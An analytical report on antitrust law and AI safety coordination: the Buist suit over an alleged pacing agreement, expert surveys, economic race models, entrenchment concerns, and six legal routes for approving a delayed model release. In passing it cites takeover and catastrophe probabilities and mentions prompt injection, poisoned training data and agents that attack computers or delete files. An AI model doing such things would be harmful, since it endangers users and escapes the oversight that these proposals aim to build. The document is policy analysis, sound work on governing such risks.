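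Under the rule of reason, the defendants could argue that pacing gives subscribers a more reliable product, since an AI agent that attacks computers without permission is defective. That argument would not cover the harm to people who don't subscribe, which Amodei also fears.

### What the subscribers lost

The plaintiffs filed their suit six days after the alleged agreement, so the agreement had little time to delay a model. This mainly weakens their claim for damages, which requires an actual loss. For an injunction, federal law requires them to show only a threatened loss.

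Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month, and the agreement delays a better model for three months. If the better model would have been worth another $4 a month to the subscriber, the subscriber loses $12. Ten million such subscribers would lose $120 million, and the companies would owe $360 million in treble damages.

Proving that the agreement caused the delay is harder. An economist could compare how often the defendants and developers outside the alleged agreement released models before and after September 12. If the defendants' average gap between releases grew from 10 weeks to 14, while the outsiders' grew from 12 to 13, something that affected all developers might explain one of the defendants' four extra weeks, and the agreement might explain the other three.

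With only a few major models a year, one late launch could distort the result. Meta would be an imperfect comparison, since its chief scientist signed the July statement. The economist would also have to account for the government's restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models over the summer.

The defendants can argue that a slower release is sometimes worth more to customers. A subscriber who uses a model to run a business might prefer a version that arrives three months late to one that deletes the company's files. Subscribers will disagree about this, which could make it harder to treat millions of them as one class.

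An earlier suit by ChatGPT users gives only limited guidance because it concerned a deal between a supplier and its customer, whereas the *Buist* plaintiffs allege an agreement between direct competitors. The ChatGPT users accused Microsoft of undermining OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud computing. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*, a federal judge in California dismissed their antitrust claim but would not send the dispute to arbitration.

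As of early December, the court had apparently not decided whether *Buist* could proceed, but the suit already gives the developers' lawyers a reason to be cautious about what executives post in reply to one another.

### From a waiver to legislation

Amodei published a second essay on November 30. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the main request is for legislation, based on five principles:

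- developers assess the risks of their models;
- they test the models and submit to audits;
- they admit embedded evaluators;
- they observe speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement;
- they pace the frontier of AI more generally.

The description of the second step had also changed. In September, the plan was for frontier companies to coordinate, but by November Amodei wanted "democratic governments and industry" to govern the pace together. A speed limit set by Congress would remove the need for an agreement between developers. The change may reflect the lawsuit, the administration's refusal, or a more developed plan.

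Anthropic acted without waiting for Congress. Amodei reported that embedded evaluators had begun work, and described this and the company's other measures as voluntary and unilateral. He also disclosed a delay in training, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The *Buist* plaintiffs would have no objection to the delay if Anthropic decided on it by itself.

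They might still argue that the delay carried out the agreement they allege. Anthropic's best answer would be a dated record of its reasons, such as a worrying test result followed by an internal decision. Its defense would be much weaker if it had asked OpenAI whether OpenAI also planned to wait.

### The Chamber of Commerce's question to antitrust experts

On November 17, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published its experts' answers to a question about AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. The experts could answer either that existing law can already distinguish genuine safety cooperation from naked restraints of trade, or that such agreements carry an obvious antitrust risk whatever their motive, so an exemption or guidance would help.

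Most of the experts opposed an exemption, but some accepted that it might have benefits. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce quotes one who conceded that without an exemption, fear of legal risk may discourage cooperation that helps competition, but still saw little reason to "clutter the law with bespoke exceptions". By contrast, another expert wanted an exemption or guidance for "any explicit coordination", warning of a slippery slope.

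For the defendants in *Buist*, the experts' disagreement about current law matters more than their disagreement about exemptions. Some thought existing law could handle legitimate cooperation, but one argued that the engineers' case may prevent courts from weighing safety against lost competition. If that expert is right, evidence that AI is dangerous will not justify an agreement that a court finds anticompetitive.

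The survey is better evidence of the arguments than of how many antitrust lawyers support each position. The Chamber chose the experts, quotes only seven answers, and gives no vote count. It also does not name the experts, so readers cannot check whether any of them has worked for a developer. The second position combined two very different remedies. One expert who chose it wanted guidance and opposed a statute, which is close to what several supporters of the first position wanted. The question also did not specify how long the slowdown would last, who had confirmed the danger, or whether anyone would supervise it, although a court would want to know all three.

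### The joint statement on cryptography

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* appeared on December 5. The companies' research had found weaknesses in cryptography, the methods that keep data and messages secret, and they had told the US government. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency wanted them to pause this research, but the companies did not announce a pause.

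The Chamber's experts had answered 18 days earlier, so their views do not cover this statement. Under the rules that applied to earlier cases, the main question would be what the two companies decided together. If each had separately restricted its own findings and they then announced the restrictions jointly, they would face little legal risk. If they had promised each other not to publish, or agreed which requests their models would refuse, they would have limited their research or products by agreement. The security agency's involvement would not by itself excuse this.

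Even then, the companies would be in a stronger position than if they had agreed to slow AI development in general. They could limit the restriction to particular weaknesses and lift it once engineers had replaced the vulnerable systems. Technical details of the weaknesses also resemble the cyberattack information that the agencies encouraged companies to share in 2014. A subscriber would struggle to prove a loss, because few people pay for a chatbot in order to break codes.

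## Whether safety coordination strengthens the largest developers

Safety agreements are easiest to reach in an industry with few companies, and they can help keep the number small. When there are only three developers, for example, each knows its rivals and can notice when one breaks a promise. But if their agreement also makes it harder for a fourth developer to catch up, it shields them from competition as well as protecting the public from dangerous models.

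*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), an economic model of deals between AI developers, accepts that when there are only a few developers, they can easily identify partners and observe violations. But each deal still takes time and money to arrange and verify.

Critics suspect that the largest developers want protection from competition. The Trump administration called their request for an exemption "moat-digging", as Law360 reported. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it "a ruse", though it also proposes a way to structure safety talks. In several economic models, however, more competitors make AI less safe.

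### A race with more teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first very powerful AI:

1. Each of n teams has a capability somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety. The highest score wins.
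4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

In the simplest version, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cost is a greater chance of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which are one in n. The gain and the cost balance when

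s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With more rivals, a team expects to win less often, so it loses less by being careless. If μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80 percent.

More teams can also reduce the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut corners but strong ones do not need to, and a larger field is more likely to contain a strong team. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 5, so that skill matters much more than cutting corners, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. With μ at 1, the same change raises it from 56 percent to 72 percent.

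Armstrong and colleagues concluded that encouraging AI teams to merge would usually lower the risk of disaster. This advice conflicts directly with the work of competition authorities, which exist partly to stop leading rivals from merging. But in the simplest version of their model, halving the enmity among five teams lowers the chance of disaster from 80 to 60 percent without removing any of them. To reduce enmity, they suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims.

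The model has one race and one winner, and it leaves out customers and courts. A regulator can use it to understand why rivalry might reduce safety, but not to decide how many developers there should be.

### Fewer developers or a common rule

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also found that the race becomes more dangerous as more companies join, because each puts more of its resources into speed and less into safety. Once there are enough companies, they race even though they expect artificial general intelligence to leave them worse off on average. A company that dropped out would still suffer if a rival caused a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

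This gives companies a selfish reason to want common rules. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, companies may support regulation because it reduces the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. A developer that asks for both regulation and an antitrust exemption could therefore be both sincere and self-interested, although that combination made the FTC's chair doubt the companies' sincerity.

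*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares having fewer developers with a rule that binds all of them. It models the period in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing human scientists. In its model, developers that arrive earlier are more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all of them.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on making models more capable | Chance of catastrophe |
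|---|---|---|
| Four developers race | 95% | 81% |
| Three developers race | 50% | 75% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 53% |
| One of three slows sharply, the others respond | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | 57% |
| Three follow a common rule that delays arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| Three follow a common rule with no limit on the delay | 0.06% | 6% |

Gan took the 75 percent assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the starting figure is 25 percent instead, the common rule without a time limit lowers the chance of catastrophe to 3.8 percent.

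The comparison between rows is more useful than the percentages. A common rule with a 12-month limit reduces the danger more than losing one of the three developers does, and it keeps all three in business. If the model is roughly right, a regulator could slow the race without accepting a more concentrated industry. But the model leaves out prices and customers, so it cannot show what the public would lose by waiting. Gan thinks the model supports treating rules on research speed differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim it proves that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

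### When rivals slow down without an agreement

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two companies would slow AI development without government help. In the paper's setup, each company chooses its speed at every moment, while knowledge about safety advances at a steady rate. A disaster that ends both companies' profits can happen whenever the more capable AI model is ahead of that knowledge.

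Whether the companies race or slow down depends on how dangerous racing is. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the companies' top speed, α the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. If the effective rate of disaster in a race is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies cannot sustain a slowdown. If it is above (1 − g)α, racing at full speed is no longer stable. Between these two values, both racing and slowing down are stable. With g at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, both are stable when the rate is between 0.5 and 1.

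Permission to talk would matter most when the danger is moderate. Both companies may then prefer to slow down but continue because each expects the other to keep racing. When the danger is very high, each company has reason to slow down on its own, which competition law already allows. When the danger is low, talking would not make a promise to slow down credible.

Fudenberg and Koh also found that a slowdown is harder to sustain when companies can hide their most capable models, because a company that cheats can build a lasting lead before its rival reacts. By contrast, Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger was lowest when nobody knew any team's capability. Teams in their model choose once and cannot respond to what rivals do, whereas companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can retaliate. Frontier developers interact repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's model fits them better on this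 point, which adds to the case for independent monitoring.

Competition can also improve safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that buy access to an AI model and bear some of the cost when it is unsafe. These companies will pay more for a safer model, and competition among them generally leads the provider to invest more in safety. The result does not cover competition between frontier developers, and it depends on the customers bearing some of the cost of unsafe models.

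The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there is limited evidence on how well the voluntary safety measures shared by several developers work in the long run.

### Agreeing on safety can produce less of it

An agreement about safety may not lead companies to take more care, even if rivalry makes them careless. *Can collusion promote sustainable consumption and production?* (Schinkel and Spiegel, 2017) models two companies whose customers pay more for greener products. The companies first choose how much to invest in sustainability and then how much to produce. They can coordinate either choice, both or neither.

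The table puts illustrative numbers into their formulas (A = 100, γ = 0.5 and r = 2 in their notation). Consumers are better off when output is higher.

| What the companies coordinate | Sustainability of each product | Output of each company |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | 33 | 44 |
| Nothing | 27 | 51 |
| Both | 20 | 40 |
| Sustainability only | 19 | 48 |

Sustainability is lowest when companies coordinate only their investment in it. A company with a greener product takes customers from its rival. Two companies that set their investment together take this loss into account, which each would ignore if it decided alone, so both invest less. The European carmakers did something similar when they coordinated the size of their AdBlue tanks.

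If the companies coordinate output instead, they compete harder on sustainability, but consumers usually still lose because the companies sell less. Consumers gain only if the products are close substitutes and investment is fairly cheap. Under much the same conditions, the companies can earn less than by competing, so they would have little reason to make the agreement.

In this model, investment would rise if competition authorities let companies agree to limit output but not to plan sustainability jointly. Authorities generally do the reverse. Requiring companies to compensate consumers fully for an output agreement does not solve the problem, since sustainability in the example then falls to 25, below the 27 reached without an agreement. The companies have to produce the competitive amount anyway, so investing no longer helps them take sales from each other.

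For AI, this is a reason to prefer minimum standards that let developers compete to do better. It is a weak argument for the three-month delay. Although the delay limits output, the argument would apply only if customers paid for safety and developers kept competing on it while they waited.

Schinkel and Spiegel found an exception when one company's investment also raises demand for its rival's product enough. Coordinating investment then produces more sustainability than competition does. In their example, demand for the rival's product must rise by more than a quarter as much as demand for the investor's.

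Preventing an AI catastrophe would benefit every developer, while making a chatbot more accurate mainly wins customers for the company that does it. Joint work is therefore easier to justify for catastrophic risks than for ordinary product quality. The comparison is loose because the model measures benefits by what customers will pay rather than by disasters avoided.

Schinkel (2023), in a later presentation, suggested that authorities ask whether an agreement would move an industry out of a bad situation and whether the industry could then stay out without it. The three-month delay does well on the second question if the software repairs last, but a permanent limit on AI progress does badly because developers would presumably race again if it were lifted.

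### How an agreement could keep newcomers out

Testing costs can favour large companies even if the test is fair. Suppose a safety test costs $20 million per model. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1 percent of its revenue on each test, while a developer with $100 million would spend 20 percent. If each released four models a year, testing would take 0.4 percent of the larger developer's revenue and 80 percent of the smaller one's.

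Measuring the cost of a test against revenue overstates the burden on a young company funded mainly by investors. If the smaller developer had raised $2 billion, one test would cost 1 percent of that. The developer would still have less money left for research, and investors might prefer a company that had already passed the test.

A delay also costs a newcomer more. An established developer can keep selling its existing models while it waits, but a newcomer with no product on the market still has to pay staff and rent computers. If that costs $30 million a month, a three-month delay costs it $90 million.

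Whoever controls certification can shut out rivals more directly, as the steel-conduit makers did when they packed a vote against plastic conduit. Even honest committee members will naturally write tests for the kinds of model they build, so a newcomer with an unfamiliar design may have to wait for a new test.

Members of a safety group may also learn one another's launch plans and avoid releasing models at the same time. This could become an unwritten custom, like NASDAQ dealers' avoidance of price quotes in odd eighths. A newcomer outside the group would have to plan without knowing the members' launch plans.

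An agreement on speed can also keep the companies in their current order. Gan notes that relative positions don't change if everyone follows the same rule. For example, a developer that is two months behind stays two months behind.

Unlike a common speed limit, a limit on capability lets other developers catch up with the leader. If nobody may release a model above a certain level until safeguards are ready, the leader has to stop there while the others continue. In the slowdown that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the company behind develops at full speed until it catches up, and the leader may pause to let it do so. A regulator worried about entrenchment should therefore prefer a temporary capability limit to a common speed limit, as long as the companies catching up have to meet the same safety requirements.

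Dario Amodei's September proposal included limits on the rate of progress, which would suit whichever company was ahead. Karpf argues that Anthropic was ahead, and that Amodei's plan was "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". For example, the government would require rivals to adopt testing that Anthropic already did. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but notes that it was not strong enough to make Anthropic delay its stock market listing.

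Karpf's point about cost is fair, since a company that already runs the tests pays the least when they become compulsory. But that advantage is weak evidence of motive, because a company that sincerely believed in the tests would also have adopted them first and then recommended them to others. A regulator can judge the rules without deciding whether the company is sincere.

### Open-weight developers

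Rules written for closed models can exclude open-weight developers, which cannot recall or repair every copy of a model. Excluding them may remove a useful check on the leading developers. In Gan's model, if every developer immediately published its discoveries about capability, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the same pace as under a common rule.

Real open-weight developers are far from this ideal. They may release a model months after finishing it and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can use what they publish. Publishing a model also doesn't make it safe. If anyone can download a model that can break into widely used software, attackers can use it before the software is repaired. So there is reason to give open-weight developers a real say in the rules, but not to exempt their models from testing.

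### What the evidence on concentration can show

Brookings wrote in 2024 that "a handful of companies" controlled frontier models, and that AI depended on cloud computing and advanced chips, two markets that were already concentrated. A newcomer may therefore have to rent computing power from a competitor. The commentary gave no market shares, which would depend on what was measured. A company can have most of the chatbot users but a much smaller share of business customers or computing power.

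A delay that leaves out close competitors would weaken the largest developers if strength is measured by their lead in ability rather than by the number of companies. In mid-2026, closed models led downloadable models in hacking ability by 4 to 7 months, according to Britain's AI Security Institute. If only the closed developers delayed their models for three months, they could lose between about two fifths and three quarters of that lead. The largest developers therefore have a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to want everyone covered.

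Many of the experts on JTC 21, the European committee that drafts AI standards, come from industry. Counting them by employer would show which companies can afford to send people, but not which companies get the standards they want, because national standards bodies cast the votes. A small developer with no expert on the committee might also agree with a larger developer that has one.

Evidence on entry is weaker, and for now the argument about testing costs rests mainly on arithmetic. The boiler and conduit cases show that a misused standard can hurt a rival, but not how many companies would stay out of the market because a fairly run test was expensive. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI has no track record, and even after it starts, there will be so few frontier developers that one closure could distort any comparison.

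### Replies to the entrenchment argument

A capability threshold like the one in Hassabis's plan would spare most small developers. The $100 million company would pay nothing while its models were well behind, but it would have to pay once they were good enough to challenge the leaders, which is when its competition would matter most. It might keep a model just below the threshold to avoid the cost.

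Free public testing would remove that problem. If a government institute ran the $20 million tests, taxpayers would pay the same amount for each company. The developers could instead share the cost in proportion to revenue. If each company needed one test, the total would be $40 million, and the smaller company would pay about $200,000. The larger would pay nearly twice the cost of its own test and might object, but it would gain from knowing that its rival's model was safe.

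Open membership helps only if newcomers can take part. A company with thirty engineers cannot send one to every meeting, so the body could accept written comments from small developers and pay independent experts to represent them. Brookings also argues for including everyone on safety grounds, because a voluntary code is only as good as its weakest link. Leading developers' precautions achieve less if a company outside the group releases an equally dangerous model.

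Supporters of coordination can also argue that an uncontrolled race concentrates power. In Gan's baseline, progress speeds up as AI does more of the research. The leader covers the first half of the distance in about 15 months and the second half in 3. A rival on the same path three months behind is only halfway when the leader finishes. A speed limit that kept the gap from widening would leave that rival much better off.

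Whether safety coordination entrenches the leading developers depends partly on what would happen without it. Their lead over downloadable models in hacking ability has been shrinking. While that continues, a limit on the pace of development protects them from competitors that are catching up. If the gap starts to widen because the leaders' models are building their successors, the limit could instead keep competitors from falling further behind.

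## Six ways to divide approval, tested on one delayed release

A testing institute is better than a competition authority at judging whether a model is dangerous, but worse at judging whether a delay goes further than necessary. This section uses a hypothetical agreement, the 60-day rule, to compare six ways lawmakers could combine the two judgements.

Five developers that together hold 80 percent of the market agree to have an independent laboratory test each new model before release. The test measures whether the model would help someone with little training to make a biological weapon. If a model fails, its developer holds it back for 60 days and works on its safeguards. Developers whose models pass can release them.

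Suppose a model fails on March 1, so its developer cannot release it until April 30. Two million subscribers would have valued the new model at $5 a month more than the old one. They lose about $10 each, or $20 million in total, and treble damages would come to $60 million.

Felstead quotes Anthropic as saying that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". The 60-day rule has a clear trigger, but it ends the delay on a fixed date whether or not the model has been repaired. A repaired model that passes a new test on day 20 must still wait 40 more days, and an unrepaired one can go on sale on day 61. A better version would end the delay when the model passes a retest, and would require a new decision to hold it back beyond 60 days.

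Miller identifies four existing paths to safety coordination and finds that they offer "different degrees of protection and oversight". Among the six routes compared here, those that give developers more protection usually also involve more oversight. The main exception is the statutory defence, which gives a lot of protection with little oversight.

### A private standard under ordinary antitrust law

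The five could start immediately. Their standards body and its laboratory would decide whether a model was dangerous, and nobody would judge the effect on competition unless somebody sued.

They would have a better case than three developers that all stop for three months, because a developer whose model passes can keep competing. In his 2026 comments for the Mercatus Center, Alden Abbott proposes that antitrust agencies ask whether a collaboration is likely to harm consumers by making it easier to restrict output, coordinate prices, exclude competitors or suppress innovation. The retest version does fairly well by that standard, but the fixed version can keep a repaired model off the market for weeks, which is hard to justify on safety grounds.

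Even with the retest version, the five would struggle, as the engineers did in 1978, to show a benefit to competition, because a biological attack would mostly harm people who never subscribed.

State attorneys general could also sue, and they may be stricter than federal officials. According to the law firm note *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*, the states want clearer federal guidance on sharing information but reject bright-line safe harbours. A rule that fits a federal safe harbour might therefore not satisfy them.

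Hanley and Rao oppose an exemption and offer their own structure for safety talks as a stopgap "until real leadership arrives in Washington". Existing cases suggest that the five developers can safely discuss how to design the test, who should run it and what a failure means, with an antitrust lawyer in the room and minutes of each meeting. They should not discuss prices, launch dates or what each company will do if its model fails. The 60-day rule breaks the last limit. In the safest private version, the result would be published and each developer would decide how long to wait.

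### A review letter on the charter

The Justice Department responds too slowly to approve a single 60-day delay, but it could approve the rule for delays in advance. If the five developers submitted the standards body's charter on September 1 and the department moved at its average pace from the 2010s, they would have an answer in early January. If the department approved the charter and a model failed on March 1, the delay could begin that day without another request.

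Singh, in *The Antitrust Risks of Anthropic's Project Glasswing and the "AI Avengers"* (2026), recommended a business review for another collaboration, Project Glasswing. Anthropic gave more than 40 companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, early access to its Mythos model so they could repair flaws in their software. Many of their smaller rivals did not get access. Singh warned that a court might treat the arrangement as an illegal exchange of information or a joint refusal to deal. A review could limit what members shared, how long they kept exclusive access and what they used the model for.

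The department could seek similar conditions for the 60-day rule. The laboratory would show detailed results only to the model's developer, the delay would end once the model passed a retest, and any developer could use the test.

The department should not rely on the developers' own assessment of the danger. Singh recalls that OpenAI held back GPT-2 in case it was too dangerous, but the large-scale harms did not follow its release. The department's lawyers cannot judge a biological test, but they could ask the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to do so. In May 2026, three companies agreed to let CAISI test their unreleased models, with biosecurity among its priorities, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to allow government safety checks* (2026).

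A favourable letter would not stop subscribers or states from bringing the $60 million claim. The five developers would need a new letter if they changed the test substantially or a sixth developer joined.

The letter's value also depends on confidence in the department. Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers* reports that Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward began directly overseeing the Antitrust Division in mid-2026 without a formal announcement. Felstead suggests that the department could encourage developers to request reviews if it thinks safety cooperation is desirable. Such encouragement seems unlikely while the administration opposes an exemption.

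### A statutory defence with notice to the Justice Department

Under the July 2026 bill, the five would judge the danger themselves and could begin a delay as soon as they notified the department. If somebody sued, they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and solely for safety.

The 60-day rule would help them prove both. Biological weapons are on the bill's list of risks, and the five would have agreed on the rule before anyone knew whose model would fail, so a plaintiff would find it hard to argue that they had designed it to help one of them catch up. Their case would be weaker if one developer had already run the test privately and knew that its next model would pass.

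If the defence failed, the five could owe the full $60 million. The retest clause would strengthen the defence, because no developer would have to keep waiting after a successful repair.

It is unclear whether one notice describing the rule would cover every later failure. Sending a new notice for each failure would be safer and would add little delay.

### A supervised self-regulatory organisation

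Congress would have to create this system, which could take years. The organisation would draft the 60-day rule, and a public regulator would approve it after hearing comments. The system would then work quickly, because each failed test would start a delay automatically.

Congress could divide the judgement as it did for electricity. The regulator would give weight to the views of the organisation's biologists on what the test measures, but would decide for itself how the rule affects competition. A delay hurts a newcomer with no older model to sell the most, so the regulator might accept the test but require the laboratory to retest a newcomer's model within a week.

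*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, raises several objections to OpenAI's June plan for federal oversight that would also apply here. Experts have not agreed on how to evaluate even biological and chemical capabilities. Legal definitions also take time. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report.

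Khan also notes that a regulator must announce any change to binding rules, invite comments and give reasons. This makes it harder for the largest developers to influence the rules quietly, but a biological test may need changes every few months. The formal rule could specify the capability to be tested and the pass mark, and leave the individual questions to the laboratory.

The government could run the tests itself. Khan thinks this could be faster and more independent than building up a private testing industry, since there are roughly five frontier developers.

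A developer that disputed its result could appeal to the regulator and then to a court. If the regulator had power over releases and used it, the five would probably also have implied immunity from antitrust suits, as the investment banks did in *Credit Suisse*.

### An emergency agreement sponsored by an agency

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already allows this route. The sponsoring agency would assess the danger, and the Attorney General would assess the restriction. The Attorney General would probably have to reject the fixed 60-day wait as broader than necessary, because a delay that ended when the model passed a retest would protect the public at least as well.

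The participants must be reasonably representative of the industry, so the agency might have to invite smaller and open-weight developers too. That would make the agreement more effective, because a dangerous model could also come from the 20 percent of the market outside the five.

The pandemic agreement took almost seven months to produce its first plan of action, so the agency would need to have the AI agreement and a plan ready before March 1. A failed test would then only put them into effect.

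The five would have the antitrust and contract defences that section 708 gives participants. A developer that disagreed could comment on the draft or decline to join, but the statute apparently offers no appeal like the one from FINRA to the SEC.

### A delay ordered by government

A government order would bind developers that had refused to join any agreement, and obeying it would not be a conspiracy. It can also be fast, as when export controls froze Anthropic's models in June. But no federal statute specifically provides for a delay after a failed biological test.

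Such a statute would have to include the power to block a release. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would have to evaluate a model before release but could not block it, so a failed test alone would not delay the release. The agency Anthropic wants could enforce the 60-day rule.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes four ways for the government to set the pace:

- It could order a temporary pause in improving frontier models.
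- It could require companies to use most of their computing power for customers and some of it for published safety research.
- It could limit which models companies use to automate AI research, for instance to those at least nine months old.
- It could set a maximum level of risk, which outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate for each company.

For the last option, the group's example limit is roughly a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. If three companies stayed at that limit for 18 months and their risks were independent, the combined chance would be about 42 percent. By comparison, the group assumes a 75 percent chance of an AI takeover in a race at full speed.

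The AI Futures Project considers the risk limit the best option if officials run it well, but warns that it depends on subjective estimates, which a government could use against a company it disliked. A pass-or-fail biological test would be harder to misuse this way if the developer could check the result.

Nobody would judge the effect on competition unless the statute required it. Congress could let the FTC comment within a few days of an order, without delaying it. A developer could challenge the order in court, but the 60 days might end before a judge ruled.

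### Joint or sequential approval

If a testing agency needs 30 days for its review and a competition authority needs 45, doing the reviews one after the other takes 75 days, which is longer than the delay itself, while doing them at the same time takes 45. Doing them in sequence makes sense for a rule that developers adopt in advance, because a competition authority needs to know the danger before it can say whether a milder restriction would work. Once a model has failed, the two reviews should happen at the same time.

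Existing proposals would bring competition regulators and standards bodies together mainly to write guidance. The Competitive Enterprise Institute wanted technical agencies to help design a safe harbour for AI. Its *CEI Comments on NIST’s Request for Information* (2026) urged the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to press the antitrust agencies for one. NIST would also help those agencies extend their 2014 statement on cyberattacks to cover prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack an AI agent, and signs of poisoned training data. The comments also recommended regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under official supervision.

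Singh describes plans for a centre where AI companies would share information about security threats, supervised by the Department of Homeland Security. Neither that centre nor the institute's proposals would have a technical agency and a competition authority jointly decide on a particular agreement. Section 708 comes closer, because each agreement needs both a technical and a competition judgement.

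A simpler form of joint review would need no new law. The five could ask CAISI to assess whether the biological test measured a real danger and how long repairs might take, then attach its report to their request for a business review letter. The Justice Department would then consider whether the rule was broader than necessary. This would partly address the doubts about the antitrust agencies' expertise that one expert raised in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey, but it would not remove the legal obstacle in the engineers' case.

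### Deference and mistaken results

A competition authority can accept that a test is sound without assuming every result is right. Suppose the laboratory tests 20 models a year, 2 of which are dangerous. Its test catches 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10 percent of safe ones. In an average year, 1.8 dangerous models and 1.8 safe ones fail, so half the delays are mistakes. At $20 million each, the mistaken delays cost subscribers $36 million a year.

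If a second laboratory's errors were independent and equally common, an appeal to it would clear about 1.6 of the 1.8 safe models each year. But it would also clear 0.18 dangerous ones, or roughly one every five or six years. An appeal panel should therefore find out why the two results differ before it lets a model go on sale.

### Deadlines and expiry dates

Officials may miss a deadline, so the rules have to specify what happens if they do. OpenAI's plan would let a developer release its model if CAISI had not finished its evaluation in time. Khan points out that the evaluation would matter only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. Under the July bill, by contrast, a delay can continue if the Justice Department does not respond.

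The choice should depend on which mistake is worse. Nobody can take back instructions for a weapon once a model has given them out, while a mistaken 14-day delay would cost subscribers about $4.7 million in the example. A reasonable compromise would let a delay begin without approval but end it after 14 days unless the testing agency confirmed the failure. The competition authority could end it sooner if the restriction was too broad.

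The delay, the rule and the official approval each need their own expiry date. If every failed retest automatically added another 60 days, a model that failed six times in a row would stay off the market for about a year, even though officials had approved only 60 days. Each extension should need a new decision. Section 708 allows an agreement to run for five years, which is a long time to rely on one biological test when Hassabis expected a standards body to update its tests perhaps every quarter.

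### Observers, minutes and secret evidence

An observer from a competition authority can stop a conversation that turns to launch dates, whereas minutes can only help to prove later that it happened. With a written rule, the five would need few meetings, so sending an observer would take little staff time.

The technical record is harder to handle because detailed test results might help somebody make a weapon. The five could keep ordinary minutes of their discussions of the rule and a separate record of the biology that only people with security clearance could read.

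OpenAI's plan would let developers redact their public safety reports to protect security and trade secrets. Khan thinks those categories are broad enough to cover almost anything. Khan proposes having developers file the complete version confidentially with a regulator and appointing someone to settle disputes over redactions. The same arrangement would let an appeal panel examine a failed test without publishing it.

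Secrecy could also hide an unfair test. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that a June executive order lets the government classify the benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier models, and that the director of the National Security Agency makes that decision. A source told Fortune that only a handful of companies attended the briefing on the framework. Smaller and open-source developers worry that such frameworks will entrench closed models. If the biological test were also classified, a developer could not tell whether its model had failed for a good reason, but an independent reviewer with clearance could check on its behalf.

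### When Washington and Brussels disagree

The European Commission could forbid the agreement even if the Justice Department accepted the 60-day rule. Each developer could still decide by itself to hold back a model that failed, but it would need a record showing that it had made the decision independently. Such a record would be difficult to produce after months of planning with four rivals.

The five developers could leave Europe out of their agreement, but a model released there could still help someone plan an attack in the United States. If the US government ordered the delay instead, they could argue that they had no choice, although the Commission might not accept a foreign order as an excuse for their conduct in Europe.

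The opposite conflict is easier to manage. If the Commission used the AI Act to restrict a model that American officials had cleared, the developer could comply in Europe and keep selling in the United States.

The five could reduce the risk of conflicting decisions by showing both authorities the same rule and evidence before adopting the rule. The retest clause would help them obtain a guidance letter from the Commission, because European law requires every restriction to be indispensable.

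### The six routes compared

The table covers only American law. It assumes that the five use the retest version and that Congress has passed any statute the route needs.

| Route | Who judges the danger | Who judges competition | Speed | Lawsuits that remain | Appeal against a failed test | What ends the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private standard | Standards body and its laboratory | A court, if somebody sues | Same day | All | Only what the body provides | Passed retest, day 60 or an injunction |
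| Review letter | The same body; the department may consult CAISI | Justice Department, then a court if somebody sues | About four months for the charter, then same day | Subscribers and states; the department if it changes its mind | Only what the body provides | Passed retest, day 60 or an injunction |
| Statutory defence | The developers | A court, if somebody sues | Same day, after notice | Antitrust suits in which the developers must prove their defence; contract claims | Only what the developers agree | Passed retest, day 60 or an injunction |
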